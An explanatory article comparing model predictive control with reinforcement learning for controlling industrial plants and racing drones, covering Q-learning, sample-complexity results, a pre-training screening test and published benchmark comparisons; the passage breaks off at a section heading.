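# Reinforcement learning as a fallback for planning, and the safety supervisors around it

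## Control with a model and without one

Automatic control is the branch of engineering that makes a machine or industrial process behave as intended without constant human adjustment. A controller reads measurements such as temperatures, levels and speeds, and sets the valves, heaters or motors that influence them. Engineers call the controlled system the plant, whether it is a distillation column, a drone or a fusion device.

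Many advanced controllers rely on a system model, which is a set of equations or a fitted function that predicts the plant's next state from its present state and the action taken. The controller plans by trying out possible actions on the model and choosing those with the best predicted results. For some plants, nobody has a model good enough to plan with. One fallback is reinforcement learning (RL), a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns through trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. On a plant that can overheat, overflow or crash, some of the errors may be expensive or lethal, so engineers who use RL often add a second component that checks each action before it reaches the plant.

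### States, actions and rewards

Planning and RL both describe the problem mathematically as a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy chemical process. The state is a pair of readings, temperature and concentration. The actions are settings such as high coolant flow or high reactant feed. Transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each next state from the current state and action. For example, from medium temperature and medium concentration, high coolant flow takes the process to low temperature with a probability of 90%, and in the other 10% of cases a disturbance leaves it where it was.

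An MDP also needs a reward, a number that scores each step, for instance by how close the process is to its target and how much energy it used. Control engineers usually minimise a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign flipped. The last component is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, so with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its original value. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) gives three interpretations of γ: an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite.

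"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Whether this holds depends partly on what the engineer includes in the state. If a plant responds to a valve only after a delay, the present reading is not enough to predict the next one, so engineers usually add recent readings and actions to the state.

A policy is a rule that maps the controller's observations to actions. Unlike a fixed schedule of actions, it responds to what has happened. Solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

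### Planning: one cycle of model predictive control

Given a complete MDP, a computer can in principle use dynamic programming to work out the best action for every state in advance. The work grows exponentially with the number of variables. A distillation column may have hundreds of state variables, as Bloor and colleagues note. Even a hundred variables with ten levels each would give 10¹⁰⁰ states.

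Model predictive control (MPC) avoids this by planning only from the state the plant is in now, and only for a limited number of steps, the horizon. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, give the version for nonlinear plants. In the notation of states s and actions a, with a horizon of n steps, the controller solves:

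> minimise F(sₙ) + Σ ℓ(sₖ, aₖ), summing from k = 0 to n − 1
>
> subject to sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, aₖ), with s₀ the measured state, and g(sₖ, aₖ) ≤ 0

Here f is the system model, ℓ is the cost of each step, and g is the list of limits the plant must stay within. F estimates the costs beyond the horizon.

As an example of the cycle, suppose a controller must raise the level in a tank from 1.0 m to 2.0 m without letting it exceed 2.4 m. Each minute, the controller can choose an inflow that adds 0, 0.3 or 0.6 m, while the outlet drains 0.1 m. It plans three minutes ahead as follows.

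1. The controller measures the level: 1.0 m.
2. It runs the model on all 27 possible sequences of three inflows. It discards the one that breaks the limit (0.6 three times, which ends at 2.5 m) and scores the others by their squared distance from the target, added up over the three predicted levels. The sequence 0.6, 0.6, 0 wins, with predicted levels of 1.5, 2.0 and 1.9 m.
3. It applies only the first inflow, 0.6, and drops the rest of the plan.
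4. A minute later it measures again. The pump has delivered less than the model predicted and the level is 1.4 m instead of 1.5 m. The controller plans afresh from 1.4 m, and the best sequence is now 0.6, 0.3, 0. The old plan would have shut the inflow at the step where the new one keeps it partly open.

MPC discards most of each plan and replans, which lets it correct for disturbances and small errors in the model. Real controllers cannot check every possible sequence of actions, because even three choices per step over a horizon of 20 steps give about 3.5 billion sequences. Most solvers instead improve the whole sequence a little at a time, using derivatives that measure how the total cost would change if each planned action changed slightly. The model must supply these derivatives. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*,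 report that the computation then typically grows only in proportion to the horizon.

### Learning from trial and error

In step 2, the tank controller started 27 times from the same level, which is impossible on a real tank. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) bases its definition of a model on this difference. A controller can query a model about any state and action in any order, whereas the real world only moves forward. Model-free reinforcement learning does not need such queries, because it improves a policy from the transitions that actually occur and never estimates a system model to plan with.

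The classic example is Q-learning. The algorithm keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state and action. The number estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each real step, from s to a new state s′ with reward r, the algorithm adjusts one entry:

> Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate of the action's value, based on this step, and the old value in the table. The learning rate α sets what fraction of that difference is added to the old value.

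In the earlier toy process, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the table holds 4 for high coolant flow at medium temperature. The controller chooses high flow, the temperature drops to low, and the reward is 2. The highest entry for the new state is 10, so the bracketed term is 2 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 7 and the entry rises from 4 to 4.7. Later, the controller makes the same choice, but the disturbance occurs, the temperature stays at medium, and the reward is 0. The highest entry for medium temperature is 5, for another action, so the bracketed term is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 4.7 = −0.2 and the entry falls to 4.68.

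Neither sum includes the 90% and 10% probabilities, which affect the table only through how often each outcome occurs. A planner given those probabilities and the low-temperature state's value of 10 could solve Q = 0.9 × (2 + 0.9 × 10) + 0.1 × (0.9 × Q) and get about 10.9 directly. Q-learning needs many repetitions to approach that figure.

According to Kaelbling and colleagues, the method converges if the learner tries each action in each state infinitely often and the learning rate α shrinks at a suitable rate. Practical versions approximate the first condition by taking a random action a small fraction of the time. Taken literally, that condition requires the learner to try dangerous actions too, such as full reactant feed into a reactor that is already too hot.

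Learning without a model takes many repetitions even in small problems. In a maze of 3,277 cells that Kaelbling and colleagues describe, Q-learning needed 531,000 steps to converge. Dyna, an algorithm that builds a model from its experience and practices on it between real steps, needed 62,000 steps but about six times as much computation. Dyna is a form of model-based reinforcement learning, which falls between planning and model-free learning because it learns a model from data and then uses that model to improve the policy.

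A table also fails when an action is a continuous quantity, such as a valve opening anywhere between 0 and 100%. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly. The policy is typically a neural network that outputs probabilities over actions. The algorithm runs the policy for a while, records the rewards that followed each action, and shifts the network's parameters to make actions followed by high rewards more likely. This calculation does not require the plant's dynamics. The probability of a whole run is a product of the policy's probabilities and the plant's, and only the policy's depend on the parameters, so the derivative of the logarithm contains no term from the plant. The estimates of this derivative are noisy because bad luck can follow a good action. Many current algorithms reduce the noise by also learning a value estimate like Q, an arrangement called actor-critic.

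### Four meanings of "no model"

Engineers who turn to RL often say they have no usable model. The phrase covers at least four situations, which do not support the same conclusion.

In the simplest case, nobody knows the equations. Bloor and colleagues say that the transition dynamics of complex industrial processes are often unavailable, and that models of batch processes are slow and expensive to build. Engineers can still plan without knowing the physics if they fit a function to measured data and use it as the model. *From Shadow to Light* (2025) describes machine learning as an increasingly common way to obtain a model where a reliable one is hard to derive from first principles.

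In other problems, the equations are known but take too long to solve. The flow of air over a wing, for example, obeys the Navier–Stokes equations. *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control* (Becktepe, Franz and colleagues, 2026) presents FluidGym, a set of simulated flow problems. Simulating one control step on a single A100 graphics processor took about 29 seconds for a two-dimensional wing section and 53 seconds for a three-dimensional one. A planner that compared 100 sequences of ten actions on the two-dimensional section, one after another, would need about eight hours to choose one action.

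RL moves that computation to the training phase. Once trained, the policy maps a state to an action with negligible computation, as *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) points out. Training can still take a lot of computation. The FluidGym experiments, for example, used more than 25,000 hours of processor time. Brandner and Lucia warn that detailed models of chemical processes can be too slow even for generating the training data.

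A model may also be fast enough but inaccurate. The tank controller recovered from a 0.1 m error by replanning, but replanning can fail when errors are larger. According to *From Shadow to Light*, actions computed on an inaccurate model can make the real system unstable even when they work well on the model. The amount of error that can be tolerated depends on the kind of error and on the planner. Bloor and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about quantities in equations of the right form from uncertainty about the form itself. If the model's errors have known limits, robust MPC can cope with them, because this variant plans for every error within those limits. Another remedy is to make the model more detailed, but Brandner and Lucia observe that this tends to produce an optimisation problem too complex to solve in real time.

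Finally, engineers may have a good simulator that they can run but cannot optimise through. Commercial packages such as Aspen, for chemical plants, and ANSYS Fluent, for fluids, can act as black boxes that return results without derivatives. *Trust-region filter algorithms utilizing Hessian information for gray-box optimization* (2025) treats this as a standing difficulty in process optimisation. It does not affect common RL algorithms, which treat the simulator as opaque anyway, as *SNAPO* (2026) notes.

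The lack of derivatives from a simulator is the weakest of the four grounds for giving up on planning. Some forms of MPC sample candidate sequences, much as the tank controller enumerated them, and need only a fast simulator. However, Reiter and colleagues note that sampling scales poorly as the horizon and the number of actuators grow. Engineers can also rewrite the simulator to supply derivatives. FluidGym supplies them throughout, but none of the six earlier flow-control benchmarks that Becktepe and colleagues compared did.

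### Model-free training on a model

The term "model-free" is misleading to newcomers. It means that the algorithm never consults a model to plan, but the training data may still come from one. A simulator is a model even if it is opaque or slow. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* that RL practitioners often have a simulator and typically treat it as part of the environment, so the algorithm itself remains model-free. Reiter and colleagues say more bluntly that many successful model-free applications use a model, at least for training.

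MPC uses its model at every step while the plant runs, whereas a policy trained in simulation needs the model only during training. The simulator can therefore be slow and intricate, with logical branches that a solver could not handle. Errors in the simulator still affect the policy, and standard RL can overfit to the particular model it trained on. A common remedy is domain randomisation, which trains the policy on many simulated variants of the plant. This assumes that the real plant lies within the range of those variants.

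An engineer can still train a policy on a model that is slow, inaccurate or opaque, with varying success. The policy has to learn on the plant itself or from the plant's past records only if there is no model at all.

### The supervisor and two disputes

A supervisor is a component between the policy and the plant. It checks each proposed action and blocks or changes the unsafe ones. Other names for it in the literature are safety filter, shield, safety layer and runtime assurance.

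Engineers disagree about whether to learn a policy at all. Reiter and colleagues collected studies that ran MPC and RL on the same task. Where the model was known, most reported that MPC did better, though the margin was under 4% of cost in two of them and 16% in a third. Some studies with poor models claimed that RL did better, but they had not tried robust control, which is designed for poor models. One group also claimed that RL did better in real-world drone racing. There are other options besides MPC and RL. According to Brandner and Lucia, most batch chemical processes run on recipes that experts tuned by hand, with simple feedback controllers to follow them.

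The other dispute is over how to keep a learning controller safe. Vernade and colleagues point out that the standard RL objective contains no limits on behaviour. Designers have to write any safety requirement into the cost function, and the learner may still violate it during training. Some researchers change the training problem, for example by capping the expected total cost of violations. Others keep the training objective and rely on a separate supervisor.

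The supervisor must predict, at least roughly, what an action will do to judge whether it is safe, and in one common design the supervisor is itself a form of MPC. Prediction requires knowledge of the plant, which the engineers lacked when they gave up on planning. Preventing an overflow may require a much cruder model than running the plant well. Much of the disagreement is about whether that is true, and about how repeated overrides affect a policy's learning and performance.

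## The case for using a model wherever one can be found

Many control theorists think engineers abandon models too early. A controller that measures the plant at every step can correct for much of what its model gets wrong, so a rough model is often enough. Fitting a rough model also tends to take far less data than learning a policy by trial and error. On this view, an engineer without a good model should fit a simple one to the available measurements, plan with it, and consider RL only if the resulting controller performs poorly.

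Chemical engineers already work much like this. *Quantitative Comparison of Model-Free Reinforcement Learning and Data-Driven Model Based Optimal Control* (2022) describes their standard procedure, which is to estimate a model from plant data (system identification), filter noise out of the measurements, and run MPC. The results are satisfactory, but the methods rely heavily on linear systems theory and are difficult to extend to nonlinear plants with an economic objective.

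Control theorists call planning with a fitted model as if the model were exactly right "certainty equivalence". The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces the idea to the 1950s. It uses this method as the baseline for every problem in its chapter on RL and finds such baselines "typically quite competitive".

### How feedback makes up for a poor model

Suppose a reactor is x degrees above its target temperature and, left alone, would be 1.1x degrees above it a minute later. The engineer's model predicts 0.9x, so the controller applies enough cooling to remove 0.9x. The real excess after a minute is 1.1x − 0.9x = 0.2x. An excess of 10 degrees falls to 2 degrees after one minute and 0.4 after two, even though the model wrongly predicts that the reactor would return to its target without cooling.

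The error does make control less accurate. If random disturbances hit the reactor every minute, the average squared deviation exceeds the best achievable value by a fraction e²/(1 − e²), where e is the error in the model's multiplier. With e = 0.2, as here, the excess is about 4%. It would be 1% with e = 0.1 and 33% with e = 0.5. At e = 1, the controller no longer stabilises the reactor.

Mania, Tu and Recht proved a general version of this for linear plants with many variables in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019). If the fitted model is off by at most ε, and ε is small enough, a controller designed as if the model were exact exceeds the optimal value of the quadratic objective by at most a constant times ε². The bound for an earlier design based on robust control was proportional to ε. Model error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of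 samples, so ten times the data cuts the first bound by a factor of ten and the second by only about three.

The weakness of this result is that ε must be small enough. Certainty equivalence needs a much more accurate model than the robust design does to guarantee that the plant will be stable. Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness matters more than the faster rate when the model is moderately wrong. A rough model is therefore enough only up to some level of error, beyond which the same controller can destabilise the plant.

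Feedback can also correct the model itself. Adaptive control, which dates from the 1960s and had early uses in aircraft and industrial plants, adjusts the controller's parameters while the plant runs. Vernade and colleagues demonstrate it on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with complicated nonlinear dynamics. They model each of its six joints as a separate damped spring:

> θ″ + 2ζω θ′ + ω²θ = τ/I + η

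Here θ is the joint's angle, ζ is a friction coefficient, ω is the joint's natural frequency, and τ/I is the motor torque divided by the inertia. The disturbance term η covers everything the spring equation leaves out. The model is useful as long as η is small, and the adaptive controller can follow a desired motion even if nobody knows the spring's parameters in advance. Vernade and colleagues combine this controller with RL, so that a learned policy chooses the motion and adaptive controllers make the joints follow it.

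### Why a model can need less data

The claim about data has a theorem behind it. Tu and Recht (2019), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, compared the two approaches on a standard problem in control theory. The plant has n state variables and d actions, and it follows

> sₜ₊₁ = A sₜ + B aₜ + noise

The penalty at each step is sᵀQs + aᵀRa, so doubling the distance from the target quadruples the penalty for that distance. A, B, Q and R are matrices, and the learner is not given A or B.

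The cleanest result concerns the modest task of estimating a given controller's future cost from each state. The controller is fixed at a = Ks and keeps the plant stable, so its expected future cost, relative to the long-run average, is proportional to sᵀPs for some symmetric n × n matrix P. Both methods estimate P from a single run of T steps.

The model-based method uses least squares to fit a matrix L that predicts the next state from the current one, then solves P = LᵀPL + Q + KᵀRK for P. The model-free method, least-squares temporal difference learning, looks for P without fitting L. It looks for the P that makes the estimated cost from each state match the cost of that step plus the estimated cost from the next state, much as Q-learning does with its table.

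For long runs, and for a particular family of plants, Tu and Recht showed that the expected squared error in P is:

> model-based: at most a constant × n² / T
>
> model-free: at least a constant × n³ / T

Both bounds also contain the same factor for how slowly disturbances die away. To reach the same accuracy, the model-free method needs a run longer by a factor proportional to n, the number of state variables. Tu and Recht also proved that no method can improve on n²/T across the family by more than a constant factor. Outside the family, the model-free error is still larger for every linear plant that the controller stabilises, but the size of the gap varies.

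Counting equations gives some intuition for the result, though it doesn't prove it. With ten state variables, L has 100 unknown entries, and each step supplies ten equations, one for each variable of the next state. Ten steps could therefore determine L if there were no noise. The model-free method also observes the whole next state, but it condenses that observation into a single number, so each step supplies only one equation about total cost. P has 55 distinct entries, so the method needs at least 55 steps. With 100 variables, the minimum is 100 steps for L and 5,050 for P.

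Finding a good controller is a separate problem, and there the gap depends on the details. Tu and Recht took a special case in which actions are free and can cancel the predictable part of the next state, because policy gradients reliably reach the optimum there. The learner gets N runs of T steps each. Policy-gradient algorithms usually subtract a baseline from the observed costs to reduce noise, and the choice of baseline changes the result a great deal:

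| Method | Excess cost of the final controller, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Fitted model | at most nd / N |
| Policy gradient, effectively no baseline | at least T²dn³ / N |
| Policy gradient, value of the current state as baseline | at least Tdn² / N |
| Policy gradient, using the advantage of each action | at least d²n / N |

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average in the same state. With the version that uses the advantage, the model-free method is worse only by a factor of d, the number of actuators, so the bounds no longer show a gap for a plant with a single actuator. The comparison also favors policy gradients, because Tu and Recht supplied exact baselines that a real learner would have to estimate.

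All of this assumes that both the dynamics and the fitted model are linear, so the model has the right form and its error goes to zero with enough data. Tu and Recht report a rule of thumb among RL practitioners that model-free methods need more data but end up with better policies, because they do not inherit a model's bias. The theorem supports the claim about data, but it does not test the claim about policies because it assumes a model without that bias.

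Later work has narrowed parts of the gap. *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Policy Gradient Methods for Stochastic LQR via Robust Linear Regression* (2025) gives model-free algorithms for the same kind of problem, and the data they need grows only as 1/ε for a target error ε. That matches the rate at which the extra cost shrinks in Mania and colleagues' result. However, this rate concerns accuracy, while Tu and Recht's gap concerns the number of variables.

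Many model-free methods for these problems also need a starting policy that already stabilises the plant. According to *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (2025), which offers an algorithm without that requirement, engineers often find such a policy by first identifying a model, which model-free methods are meant to avoid. No comparable theorem exists for neural-network policies on nonlinear plants, but experience also favours using a model there. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Model-based Control* (2025) notes that, without prior knowledge of the system, such policies can need an impractically large number of interactions with the real plant.

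### Where learning overtakes MPC

*Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Lin, McPhee and Azad, 2019) reports a test of both methods on adaptive cruise control, where a car follows another at a one-second gap. MPC and RL used the same simple model, in which the lead car holds a constant speed and the following car reaches a commanded acceleration after a short lag. On a plant that matched this model exactly, MPC with a five-second horizon came within 0.1% of the optimal cost, and the RL policy came within 5.8%. When the test began with a car cutting in closer than in any training run, the RL policy's excess cost rose to 17.2%, while MPC stayed at the optimum.

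The ranking reversed when Lin and colleagues moved both controllers to a detailed simulation of a 2015 Toyota Prius, which added a control delay of 0.2 seconds, a limit on engine power, and a lead car whose speed varied. MPC's cost was now 7.5% higher than RL's on a city driving cycle, 22.2% higher on an aggressive one and 52.2% higher on a highway one. MPC kept the gap to the lead car more accurately on all three, but it changed acceleration much more abruptly, which the cost function penalised.

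This is weaker evidence for learning than it appears. The RL policy had trained only on the simple model, so it had learned nothing about the delay or the power limit and just happened to react less sharply to them. Lin and colleagues also knew the delay from earlier road tests and included it in the simulated car, but left it out of MPC's model. They acknowledge that they did not try robust or stochastic MPC.

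In *Benchmarking model-free and model-based optimal control*, Koryakovskiy, Kudruss and colleagues (2017) looked for the amount of model error at which RL starts to outperform MPC. The simulated task was to swing up a pendulum hinged to a cart and balance it, and the model left out friction in the hinge. They trained an RL policy for 200,000 attempts without friction, then for another 10,000 with it. An idealised MPC controller, with unlimited computing time but no friction in its model, did better while the friction was low. RL overtook it at a friction coefficient of 0.04 N·s/m², which changes the energy used by about 6%. Without the additional practice, RL overtook it only at about 0.09.

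Such a low break-even point would count against planners if the model's errors could not be corrected. It also applies only to one small system with one kind of error, so an engineer cannot rely on it for a different plant.

### A test to run before training

Both groups had to train an RL policy to find out which method would perform better. In *To Learn or Not to Learn*, Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) propose a test to run before training. It needs a model of the plant and some measured runs, and it aims to rule out problems on which RL is unlikely to beat MPC.

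The test begins by fitting bounds on the disturbances, wide enough for the model to reproduce every measured run (this makes it a conformant model). It then asks how much better a controller could do with perfect knowledge of those disturbances. In simulation, it draws random starting states and random disturbance sequences from within the bounds, and it runs two MPC controllers on each combination. The nominal one plans as if there were no disturbance. The other, called the oracle, receives the whole disturbance sequence in advance. The relative saving on one run is

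> δ = 1 − (oracle's cost) / (nominal controller's cost)

and the knowledge advantage κ is the average of δ over all the runs. If the nominal controller incurs a cost of 50 and the oracle 40, δ is 0.2. A κ near 0 means that even perfect knowledge would hardly help, so the test stops there and recommends MPC.

If κ is high, the second part checks whether a learner could acquire any of that knowledge. It computes the residual at each step k, which is the model's prediction error:

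> r(k) = measured output − predicted output

Part of this error may be random, and part may depend on the state and action just before it, as when a model always underestimates drag at high speed. The test uses a statistic, ρ̃, to measure how strongly the residuals depend on the preceding states and actions. ρ̃ ranges from 0 to 1 and also detects nonlinear relationships.

Finite data produce a positive ρ̃ even when there is no relationship. To correct for this, the test pairs the residuals of each run with the states and actions of another, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this 999 times. It sets a threshold q that scrambled data exceed only about 5% of the time. The learnability is then

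> ρ = max(0, (ρ̃ − q) / (1 − q))

With pure random noise on one benchmark, for example, ρ̃ was 0.097 and q was 0.101, so ρ = 0. A constant error also gives no dependence, as it should, because standard forms of MPC can remove a constant offset.

Schulte and colleagues applied the test to five simulated problems. Three involve a cart-pole, a pole that the controller must keep upright on a moving cart. The others are a stirred chemical reactor and a quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. They then tuned and trained two popular RL algorithms, PPO and SAC, on every problem to check whether the test was right. The table gives the better algorithm's average cost and how many of its five training runs, each with a different random seed, beat MPC.

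| Problem and model error | κ | ρ | MPC cost | Best RL cost | RL wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, random noise on velocity | 0.11 | not needed | 101.4 | 103.5 (SAC) | 0 of 5 |
| Cart-pole, random noise on all four state variables | 0.88 | 0.00 | 88.0 | 93.3 (SAC) | 0 of 5 |
| Cart-pole, unmodelled track force | 0.98 | 0.98 | 104.2 | 96.3 (SAC) | 5 of 5 |
| Chemical reactor, wrong reaction rates | 0.003 | not needed | 1332.1 | 1345.5 (PPO) | 0 of 5 |
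| Quadrotor, unmodelled ground effect | 0.04 | not needed | 4.07 | 4.59 (PPO) | 0 of 5 |

The test was right every time. In the second row, perfect knowledge would have helped a great deal, but the noise was random, so there was nothing to learn. The reactor model overestimated one rate constant by 10% and underestimated the other by 5%, but the reactor responds slowly compared with the one-minute control interval, so MPC had time to compensate. The quadrotor flew a few centimetres above the floor, where deflected air adds lift that the model omitted. That error varies with height and could in principle be learned, but feedback corrected most of it.

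Only the cart-pole with the track force passed both parts. The force came from friction and an uneven track, neither of which was in the model. SAC beat MPC in all five runs, while PPO failed to converge.

The test took between 3 and 10 minutes on the four problems it screened out, whereas tuning and training the better RL algorithm took between 21 minutes and just over 3 hours, so the test was 7 to 21 times faster. Its bottleneck is fitting the disturbance bounds. On a chain of masses and springs, this step took about 2 minutes with two measured outputs and 73 minutes with eight, and with ten it exceeded Schulte and colleagues' two-hour limit. The other steps together took less than three minutes. For now, the test suits small plants or single units, and a whole distillation column with dozens of sensors is probably too large for it.

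The value of κ is closer to an upper limit on the benefit of RL than to a forecast of it, because the oracle receives future disturbances that no real controller could foresee. On the track-force problem, κ was 0.98, yet RL reduced the cost by less than 8%. A low κ is therefore more informative than a high one, which suits a test meant for ruling problems out. None of the five problems had a κ between 0.11 and 0.88, so they give little guidance on where to set the threshold.

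### Learning the error instead of the policy

A high ρ means that the model's errors are predictable from the state and action. RL can exploit that, but an engineer can also use it to improve the model. The track force depends only on the cart's position and velocity, so one could fit it to the recorded runs and add it to MPC's equations. Schulte and colleagues showed that RL can beat a planner whose model lacks the force. They mention learning-based MPC of this kind but did not include it in the comparison, so whether RL would beat a planner that had learned the force remains open.

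Koryakovskiy and colleagues compared adaptive MPC on the pendulum with an RL policy given additional practice. They gave MPC a friction term with an unknown coefficient, which it estimated from recent measurements. Its performance then stayed almost constant across the whole range of friction. With unlimited computing time, the adapted MPC exceeded the optimal cost by about a tenth as much as the RL policy did. The version fast enough for real-time use did worse than the RL policy when the friction coefficient was below about 0.07 and better when it was above. MPC also adapted during the task itself, whereas the policy's 10,000 additional attempts, at five seconds each, amount to about 14 hours on the plant.

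The pendulum was a favourable case for modelling because the engineers knew they had left out friction. RL did not require that knowledge. When nobody can identify the missing effect, engineers can still fit a flexible function, such as a neural network, to the residuals, but this takes more data and the function may be wrong where data are sparse.

In other cases the error lies in a forecast. *Should we use model-free or model-based control?* (El Hajj Chehade, Cho and colleagues, 2024) compared RL and MPC on a battery that charges when electricity is cheap and discharges when it is expensive. RL's cost was 7.36% above the optimum and MPC's was 13.10%, hardly better than the 14.77% of a simple rule that charges whenever the price is below average. When MPC was given the true future prices and demand instead of forecasts, it reached the optimum exactly, so its loss came from the forecasts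 and not from the battery model. Some of that loss is unavoidable because no forecaster is perfect, but RL's result shows that a good part of it could have been avoided. However, RL used about three million samples, while the forecaster used three thousand.

The modellers' case and the screening test both depend on having a model or the data to fit one. A plant that already runs under a simple controller can usually supply data without much danger. For the chain of masses, Schulte and colleagues kept an ordinary feedback controller in charge and added small random forces to its commands, which is far milder than letting a policy explore. An unbuilt plant has no such records. Even decades of records can cover little of a plant's range, because operators keep it near its usual settings.

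Grey-box models combine physical equations with functions fitted to data. Fraunhofer ITWM, a German institute for industrial mathematics, describes a project with the chemical company BASF in which, as is common, the engineers understand the distillation stage well but only partly understand the reactions that precede it. They keep the physics for distillation and use historical process data to fill the gaps in the reactor model. This leaves much less to fit than modelling the whole plant from data would.

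A larger example, COMPAS, went into use at Evonik Oxeno, a chemical producer with sites in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. Its parent company, Evonik, described the project in November 2026. The physics was known, but a full simulation could take hours. The team built the simulation from physical models and laboratory data on the materials, and checked it against real operating data. They then ran it on more than a million operating scenarios, including many that had never occurred at the plant, and trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second.

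One application is the production of 1-butene, which takes a lot of energy to separate from a mixture of very similar molecules. Operators traditionally leave a safety margin to be sure of meeting the quality specification, and this margin uses extra steam. COMPAS uses current process data to recommend the operating point that meets the specification with the least energy. Evonik reports that in the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% and CO₂ emissions by more than 8.8%. The team expects eventual savings of 9 to 18%. The company's own figures compare COMPAS with its previous operation, so they do not show how an RL policy would have done on the same plant.

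COMPAS also leaves the final decision to a human operator, who sees its recommendations on a dashboard within seconds. That is fast enough for choosing a separation column's settings, but a controller in a drone race has to choose many actions every second.

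## The case for learning the policy directly

Some engineers regard RL as more than a last resort. They argue that it can outperform planning even where a good model exists, and their usual example is drone racing. They accept that a planner with a good model is hard to beat at the problem it solves, but they argue that this problem is often a simplified version of the real task, because a solver that must answer within milliseconds needs a smooth cost function and a short horizon. RL can use almost any reward, including one much closer to the task.

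### Three ways to set up a race

In a drone race, a quadrotor has to fly through a series of gates in a fixed order as fast as possible. The optimisation problem is to minimise the finishing time, subject to the drone's dynamics, its thrust limits and the positions of the gates. Solving it with the full dynamics takes hours, so no controller can do it in flight. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) compared three ways around this.

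Trajectory tracking solves the full problem once, before the race, and produces a timetable that specifies the drone's position, speed and orientation at every instant. In flight, MPC minimises the squared deviation from this timetable.

Contouring control keeps a route but drops the timetable. Over its horizon, MPC minimises

> (distance from the route)² + penalty on fast rotation − ρ × progress along the route

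and so chooses the drone's speed as it goes. The weight ρ sets how much progress is worth relative to accuracy. The route can come from a crude model that treats the drone as a single point.

The learned policy has neither a timetable nor a route. Its reward at each step is

> (previous distance to the next gate) − (present distance) − 0.01 × rotation rate

with a penalty of 10 for a crash and a bonus of 10 for completing the run. A drone that moves from 5.0 m to 4.8 m from the gate while rotating at 3 radians per second earns 0.2 − 0.03 = 0.17.

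This reward is technically a stand-in too, because lap time arrives too rarely to guide learning. Without discounting, a slow drone would earn about as much as a fast one for covering the same distance, so the incentive to fly fast comes from the discount factor and the limited length of each training run. Unlike the other two objectives, though, the reward leaves the path and the timing open.

### The 2023 comparison

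All three controllers used the same nominal model, a simple set of equations for a rigid flying body. The two planners optimised with it, and the RL algorithm PPO trained its policy in simulations of it. Song and colleagues tested the controllers on the nominal drone, on a more realistic simulation with detailed rotor aerodynamics, and on a real racing drone. The simulated tests used 50 random starting positions and a delay of 40 milliseconds. Drag and thrust varied randomly during testing, even for the nominal drone. The table gives the average lap time and the success rate.

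| Drone | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal simulation | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulation | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The planners were faster on the nominal drone when they finished, but they often crashed. The fastest possible trajectory uses all the available thrust all the time, which leaves none to correct errors. On the real drone, trajectory tracking crashed immediately after launch. Earlier teams had to slow both planners down to fly this track reliably, to 6.12 seconds a lap for trajectory tracking and 5.8 seconds for contouring control.

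All three methods used the same model equations, and the real drone departed from them in the same ways for each method. But the policy's training added the delay measured on the real drone and random variation in drag and thrust.

Song and colleagues also raced a learned policy on a more powerful drone against three professional pilots, including the 2019 Drone Racing League champion. The policy, trained in ten minutes on an ordinary workstation, beat all three. But it had almost perfect position data from a motion-capture system, which the pilots lacked, and it reacted with less delay than they did.

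### A better optimiser or a better objective?

The result could have arisen because RL is better at optimising or because it had a better objective to optimise. Song and colleagues tested both explanations.

For the first, they trained a policy on the same cost, with the same weights, that MPC minimised in trajectory tracking. The policy did no better than MPC. It followed the timed trajectory less accurately on both the nominal and the realistic drone. Both controllers lapped in about 4.9 seconds on the nominal drone and failed on the realistic one.

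The second test used the same RL algorithm and changed only the objective. One policy learned to follow the timetable and the other to make progress towards the gates, both without random variation in training. Both flew well on the nominal drone. On the realistic one, the timetable policy failed, while the gate-progress policy passed every gate with little loss of speed.

The objective affects how the drone responds when, for example, a weak battery leaves it half a metre behind schedule. The tracking cost rewards catching up, even if the quickest way to do so clips a gate. A policy trained on gate progress has no schedule to catch up with, and it steers towards the middle of the gate because it has learned that positions near the edge tend to lead to crashes.

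These tests cover three of the four combinations of method and objective. Song and colleagues did not test the fourth, a planner that optimises gate progress, because classical solvers cannot handle that objective. This limitation applies mainly to solvers that rely on derivatives. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) instead averages many random action sequences, giving more weight to those that score better on the objective. *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing* (2025) presents an MPPI controller that races without a reference trajectory. In simulation, on a desktop graphics card, its completion times were close to those of contouring control. The need for a stand-in objective is therefore partly due to particular solvers rather than to planning itself.

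### The planners' rematch

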